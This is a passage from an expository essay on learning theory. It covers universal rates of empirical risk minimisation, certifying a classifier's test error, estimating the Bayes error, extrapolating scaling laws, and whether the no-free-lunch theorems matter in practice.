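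The margin exponent α leads to the same conclusion. For classes of finite VC dimension that contain the Bayes classifier, ρ in the ERM rate is practically 0, and the rate is close to n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)). This is n^(−0.67) for α = 1 and n^(−0.52) for α = 0.1. Every α above 0 gives a rate faster than n^(−1/2), but no single exponent above 1/2 holds for all such α.

Hanneke and Moran prove the nearly exponential rate with a rule that takes too much computation to run on a large problem. The strategy for the game requires noise-free labels, so the rule tries all 2^b possible labellings of each batch of b inputs (more than a billion when b is 30) and picks the best result on held-out data.

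If the class is misspecified, these rates describe convergence to the error of the best classifier in the class, not to L*. On the example inbox, ERM over the five thresholds converges exponentially fast to an error of 25%, while the Bayes error is 17%. Hanneke and Moran's rule for infinite classes also trains a universally consistent rule and keeps that rule if it does clearly better on held-out data. With thresholds at any whole number, its error on the inbox would therefore tend to 17%, below the error of the best threshold. But the theorem gives no rate for the fall from 25% to 17%.

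A universal rate bounds the excess error only from above, so the error can still rise at some sample sizes, as in the earlier example of ERM with two constant classifiers.

### What ERM achieves

ERM can be much worse than the best rule for universal rates, although any form of ERM is nearly as good as the best rule in the classical theory. Hanneke and Xu (2024) prove in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* that when the class can reach an error of 0, ERM has four possible rates: e^(−n), 1/n, log(n)/n and arbitrarily slow. These rates apply to the worst way of choosing among classifiers that tie for the fewest training mistakes.

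ERM can lose the exponential rate when learning thresholds on the whole numbers. Suppose every label is 0. The simple rule from before always predicts 0, so it makes no mistakes. ERM may place the threshold just above the largest number in the training set, and it then errs whenever a new number is larger than all the earlier ones. For some distributions, the probability of this is of order 1/n.

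The factor log n appears for the class in which exactly one whole number has label 1. If every label in the data is 0, ERM has to pick an unseen number, and it may pick the most probable of the unseen numbers. With 190 equally likely numbers, a training set of 1,000 examples has about a 63% chance of missing at least one. The expected error is then 0.33%, more than three times 1/n.

The follow-up paper *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) drops the assumption that the class can reach an error of 0. The excess error of ERM falls at rate e^(−n) for finite classes and o(n^(−1/2)) for infinite classes of finite VC dimension. If the VC dimension is infinite, ERM converges to the best error in the class arbitrarily slowly or not at all. For finite VC dimension, the proof bounds the excess by a constant times √(D/n), where D is the probability that the chosen classifier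 disagrees with a best one. D tends to 0 as n grows, so the excess falls faster than n^(−1/2).

The table compares the best rule with ERM. "Perfect" means that the class can reach an error of 0.

| Class | Best rule, perfect | Best rule, any distribution | ERM, perfect | ERM, any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more classifiers, finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Whole-number thresholds | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
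| One whole number has label 1 | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) | log(n)/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Thresholds on an interval | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Faults in one factory | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) | slow | slow |
| All measurable classifiers on an interval | slow | slow | slow or worse | slow or worse |

The gap is widest in the factory example. Even if no machine is faulty, ERM may predict faults in all the machines of a large factory that are missing from the training set, because these predictions cause no training mistakes. A rule that predicts only the faults that appear in the training set makes no mistakes at all.

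ERM can converge faster when the Bayes classifier is far from most of the class. Hanneke and Xu take the class of classifiers that answer 1 on exactly one number, and add a classifier that always answers 1. If this added classifier is the Bayes classifier, ERM converges exponentially, because every other classifier either makes the same predictions on every input that occurs or is worse by at least some fixed amount. If always answering 0 is best, the class has members arbitrarily close to the best error, and ERM is only guaranteed a rate of o(n^(−1/2)).

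## What can be guaranteed about a classifier that has been trained?

The rates in the previous section depend on assumptions that we cannot confirm from a training set. We can test a trained classifier to certify its present error rate without assuming anything about the shape of the underlying distribution. But we cannot tell from the test how far that error is above the Bayes error, or what it would be after training on more data.

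### The present error rate

Suppose a developer sets aside m examples before training and afterwards counts the classifier's mistakes on them. These examples played no part in choosing the classifier, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of mistakes differs from the true error rate by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

For 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, this margin is 1.4 percentage points. It holds for every distribution, including Devroye's, and every classifier, including a neural network too large for the VC bound to be useful.

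Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin wide enough for error rates near 50%, where the test is least precise. The test is more precise when mistakes are rare. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 test examples, its error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. But the guarantee covers only the average over all inputs. A group that makes up 1% of the inputs has about 100 test examples, so the Hoeffding margin for that group is 13.6 percentage points.

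The guarantee weakens if the developer uses the same test examples to choose between classifiers. For the best of k classifiers, the 2 in the formula becomes 2k, which widens the margin very slowly. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, consider someone who picks the best of 100 million models on 20,000 examples. With probability above 99%, they calculate, the model's score is within 3.4 points of its true error rate. (Their formula actually gives 2.4 points.)

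This calculation assumes that the developer lists all the classifiers before seeing any scores. Using the scores to build the next classifier can make the measured error rate much less accurate. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, so that every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. A developer tests 1,000 random labellings of the inputs on 10,000 examples, reverses each one that is wrong more than half of the time, and combines them all in a majority vote. Each labelling is then right on about 50.4% of the test examples by luck, and the vote is right on about 60%. The vote's measured error rate is therefore about 40%, which is ten points too low. The margin for the best of 1,001 classifiers listed in advance would have been 2.3 points.

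A bound can allow for the developer's use of test scores by counting every classifier the developer might have produced. Goldblum and colleagues note that 280 characters of code can specify a strong image classifier. If the training data and random seed are fixed, programs of that length can produce at most 128²⁸⁰ classifiers, and with 50,000 test examples the margin for all of them at once is 11.7 points. This holds however the developer uses the scores, but the guarantee is much weaker than one from a fresh test set.

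Reusing test sets seems to have done little harm to the best-known benchmarks. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new images for CIFAR and for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Goldblum and colleagues report that the best models kept nearly the same ranking. Accuracy dropped, which Recht and colleagues attributed to slight differences between the old and new images.

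A changed distribution is the more serious problem, because no number of test examples from the original distribution protects against it. In the example inbox, the filter that flags messages with two or more links has an error rate of 25% on the owner's mail, but testing it on that mail would not reveal that its error rate on the colleague's mail is 43%.

A developer with no examples to spare can get a weaker certificate from the training set. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a bound that assigns every classifier h in a countable class a prior probability P(h) before training. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

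error rate ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

Grünwald and Langford's fix for their Bayesian classifier minimises almost the same expression, which does not include the size of the model class. If P(h) is higher for classifiers that compress to smaller files, the bound is low for any classifier that fits the data and compresses well. Wilson cites a related bound, which shows with 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

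### The distance from the Bayes error

An error rate of 25% may be close to the best possible or far from it. To find out which, we would need to estimate L*, and no method can do this reliably for every distribution.

As in the earlier example with very narrow stripes, noisy labels and fixed ones can look the same in a training set. Suppose there are 100 million equally likely inputs, and the labels are either fresh coin tosses every time (L* is 50%) or fixed by one coin toss per input (L* is 0). As long as no input occurs twice, the training set looks the same in both cases. The distances from any estimate of L* to 0% and to 50% add up to at least 50 points, so on at least one of these distributions the estimate is off by 25 points or more on average. With 1,000 examples, the chance of a repeated input is only 0.5%, which reduces this lower bound to 24.9 points. Always answering 25%, without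 using the data, would never be off by more than 25 points.

Repeated inputs make the two cases easy to tell apart. A training set of 100,000 examples contains about 50 pairs with the same input. About half of these pairs have different labels if the labels are noise, and none do if each input's label is fixed. Yet the training set covers at most 0.1% of the inputs, so a classifier trained on it has an error rate of about 50% in either case. Estimating the Bayes error can therefore take far less data than training a classifier that reaches it.

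Even so, there is no guaranteed rate. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that for any method of estimating L* and any sequence a_n that tends to 0, there is a distribution on which the expected error of the estimate is at least a_n for infinitely many n. In their construction, as Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) explain in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, the probability of label 1 at each input is 0, ½ or 1. An argument with such distributions runs as follows:

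1. Divide the inputs into blocks with total probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For each block, toss a coin to decide whether its labels are noise or fixed. A noisy block with probability q adds q/2 to L*, and a block with fixed labels adds nothing.
2. For each block, choose a sample size n large enough that a_n is below q/8.
3. Split the block into so many equally likely inputs that a sample of size n almost never contains the same one twice. The sample then gives no sign of which kind of block it is, so the estimate is off by about q/4 on average.
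4. It follows that at each chosen n, at least a fifth of all the ways the coins can land give an expected error above a_n. Some way of landing must therefore do so for infinitely many blocks.

A flat learning curve therefore cannot show whether the remaining error comes from noise or from the model class. In the example inbox, the error rate of ERM over thresholds levels off at 25%, of which 17 points come from noise and 8 from the class. An inbox with 25% noise and no approximation error could produce much the same curve.

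A developer can at least bound L* from above, since no classifier has an error below it. If a richer model misclassifies 18% of 10,000 fresh test examples, L* is at most about 19.4%. There is no general bound from below, because labels that look like noise may follow a pattern too fine for any model tried so far to detect.

Labelling each input twice would give a lower bound on L*. If two independent labels for the same input disagree in a share D of cases, then D is the average of 2η(X)(1 − η(X)). This is also the limiting error of the nearest-neighbour rule, so Cover and Hart's inequalities place L* between (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2 and D. If 18% of the pairs disagree, L* is between 10% and 18%, apart from sampling error in D. This works when several people can judge the same photograph, but not for an outcome that happens only once, such as whether a patient recovers.

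If η can't change faster than some fixed limit, neighbouring inputs can take the place of repeated ones. Under a smoothness assumption of this kind, *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* (2013) gives an estimate of L* whose error shrinks as n^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. For squared loss, the equivalent of L* is the lowest possible mean squared error, which Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues estimate by half the average squared difference between the labels of neighbouring examples. With d features, the error of their estimate is of order n^(−1/2) for d = 3 or 4, and n^(−2/d) for larger d. The more obvious method, which measures the loss of a consistent rule on held-out data, has a guaranteed rate of n^(−2/(2+d)) for d ≥ 2. With ten features, halving the guaranteed error takes 32 times as much data by the neighbour method and 64 times as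 much by the held-out method.

They want to decide which features to collect, and each set of features needs its own estimate. In one of their examples, the lowest possible loss is 0.69 with feature 1 alone, 0.59 with feature 2 and 0.19 with feature 3. But features 1 and 2, the two worst alone, form the best pair, with a loss of 0.04, while features 2 and 3 form the worst, with 0.16.

### The error after more data

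To forecast the effect of more data, people usually train on several smaller sets and fit a power law,

L(n) ≈ L_∞ + A n^(−α),

where L_∞ is the floor that the curve approaches. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces such fits back to 1993. For language models, where they are known as scaling laws, the loss is usually log loss and the formula also includes the number of parameters N:

L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β,

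with D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues, who proposed this version in 2022, estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. With that β, halving the last term takes about 12 times as much text.

These fits can be very good within the range of the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that the best power law in the amount of data had a mean squared error 50 to 100 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve. It also warns that leaving out the floor can reduce the fitted exponent to less than half its correct value. The table shows why this matters by comparing a curve with a floor of 10% and an exponent of 0.5 to one with no floor and an exponent of 0.19.

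| Training examples | Floor of 10% | No floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2,000 | 17.1% | 17.6% |
| 4,000 | 15.0% | 15.4% |
| 8,000 | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 80,000 | 11.1% | 8.8% |
| 8,000,000 | 10.1% | 3.7% |

Up to 8,000 examples, the curves differ by at most half a percentage point, which is less than the margin of error of a test on 10,000 examples. At eight million examples, one error rate is nearly three times the other.

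*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found this problem in practice. Its scaling laws extrapolated successfully by a factor of ten. Further out, independent fits diverged, even though each used 128 training runs and the fits agreed well near the data. Their estimates of the floor varied widely. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows with simulated runs that uncertainty about the exponent also matters more the further a law is extrapolated. If the exponent is off by 0.02, the forecast of the excess over the floor is off by 5% at ten times the data and by 15% at a thousand times.

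The accuracy of a forecast also depends on the formula. *Skaling* (2026) used training runs that needed little compute to forecast the loss of 112 runs that needed much more. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula was off by about 2.3% on average, and by 3.5% when data and parameters were in the best proportion, the one a developer would want to use. A new formula reduced the average error to 0.6%. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that another new formula forecast accurately when several dimensions were scaled up tenfold at once. Both papers tested extrapolation over moderate distances.

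A curve can also bend because the model starts to use different features. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a search for the shortest description of the labels, as in the minimum description length principle. Suppose a complex feature takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a simple shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per label. The complex feature gives a shorter total description only beyond 100,000 examples, so smaller experiments would not reveal the change. According to the paper, the change can make a model more robust if the shortcut was spurious, or less robust if the complex feature is itself unreliable.

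*From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a fitted power law summarises one regime without identifying a mechanism, and that it can fail when the data distribution changes or the model's behaviour changes qualitatively. A forecast of the loss also does not establish how well a model will do on particular tasks, which *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes as still hard to predict.

A scaling law is therefore an empirical regularity that neither consistency nor VC theory implies. Consistency concerns only the limit of infinite data, and many different error curves lie below the VC bound. A power law fails for the mail filter that memorises senders, whose expected error is 13.1% with 100 messages and 6.0% with 10,000. A power law without a floor through these two points predicts 1.3% at 10⁸ messages and 0.06% at 10¹⁶, but the true values are 2.6% and 1.1%. Power laws also fit badly when the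 error rises with more data, as Yan and colleagues found.

### Do the no-free-lunch theorems matter in practice?

Devroye's and Wolpert's theorems show that no learning method is guaranteed to do well on every problem. Researchers disagree about whether this should worry anyone who works with real data.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that it should not, because the problems behind these theorems are very unlike real ones. They measure this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Random labels almost never have a short program. The chance of describing them in k fewer bits than their full length is at most about 2^(1−k), so shortening them by 100 bits is practically impossible. Yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tested to well below full length,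 even counting the bits needed to store the network.

Their second finding is that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns, even on data they were not designed for. Goldblum and colleagues turned rows of tabular data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images with one pixel per feature, and trained image classifiers on them. The classifiers did well, and a bound based on their compressed size came close to their test error. The language model GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas, and even untrained networks with random parameters gave higher probability to repetitive sequences. Wilson points out that specialised methods for images, text and tables have increasingly given way to one architecture, the transformer, which would be hard to explain if these problems had no structure in common.

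The best reply accepts all this evidence and asks what justifies applying it to the next problem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. A function maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to the same range, and we know that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. But

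x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19,

also fits, and it sends 0 to 9. Each function belongs to a class of 361 functions, so a bound based on the size of the class treats them alike. Nothing in the three observations favours the first.

Past experience does not settle the matter either. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each earlier problem as one example and the next problem as the new input. Without a prior preference, every possible next problem is compatible with equally many continuations of the past. Wolpert similarly argues that a scientist choosing among favourite algorithms forms, together with them, another learning algorithm, so the theorem applies again. The compressibility of past datasets is therefore a good reason to expect the next one to be compressible only if one already assumes that the future resembles the past. Almost everyone makes this assumption about the world,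 but it is not a theorem.

"Simple" is also less definite than it sounds. A very short program can produce labels that alternate in stripes of width 0.001, yet the histogram rule does no better than guessing on them with a million examples. Simple data help only a learner that prefers the same kind of simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. Wilson's bound also holds for every choice of P(h), including one that favours bizarre functions. We cannot tell from the mathematics alone which priors will give low bounds on real data.

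*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) raises this objection to explanations of why networks that fit their training data exactly still predict well. Classical theory links a simple model class to a small gap between training error and true error. The newer explanations rely instead on the simplicity of a single model, meaning its small coefficients or short description, but no theorem connects that property by itself to good predictions. Wilson's bound partly answers the objection because it covers individual models, but only relative to a prior chosen before seeing the data.

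There is also evidence that the usual preference for simplicity does not suit every problem. Teney and Jiang (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, let networks learn their own activation functions. The learned functions were nearly the same as the standard ones on image tasks, but functions that favour more complex patterns did better on tabular data, regression and some algorithmic tasks. These results are evidence against using one fixed degree of simplicity for all problems, but not against the claim that real problems are far from random.

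Both sides recommend a preference for short programs. Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring length relative to all the information already available, which gives an ideal predictor that no computer can run. They prove that another method can predict better than this ideal only to the extent that it contains additional information about the data. But they deny that data alone could justify the preference for short programs.

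The number of training examples needed for a guarantee depends on how short a program we assume can compute the labels. Suppose we know that a program of at most 1,000 bits computes the true label of every input. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ such programs, so if we choose any one that fits 70,000 training examples, its error rate is at most 1% with 99% confidence, whatever the distribution of the inputs. If the limit is a million bits, the same guarantee takes about 69 million examples. Without a limit, no number of examples is enough to guarantee that error rate for every distribution. Goldblum and colleagues' results make a limit plausible for familiar kinds of data, but they don't establish one for a new problem.

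Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that anyone needs a general claim that the world is simple. They argue that because ERM needs a model class as well as data, its user only has to defend that class for the problem at hand. Someone building a classifier for X-ray images can appeal to what radiologists know about X-rays and then check the result on fresh images.
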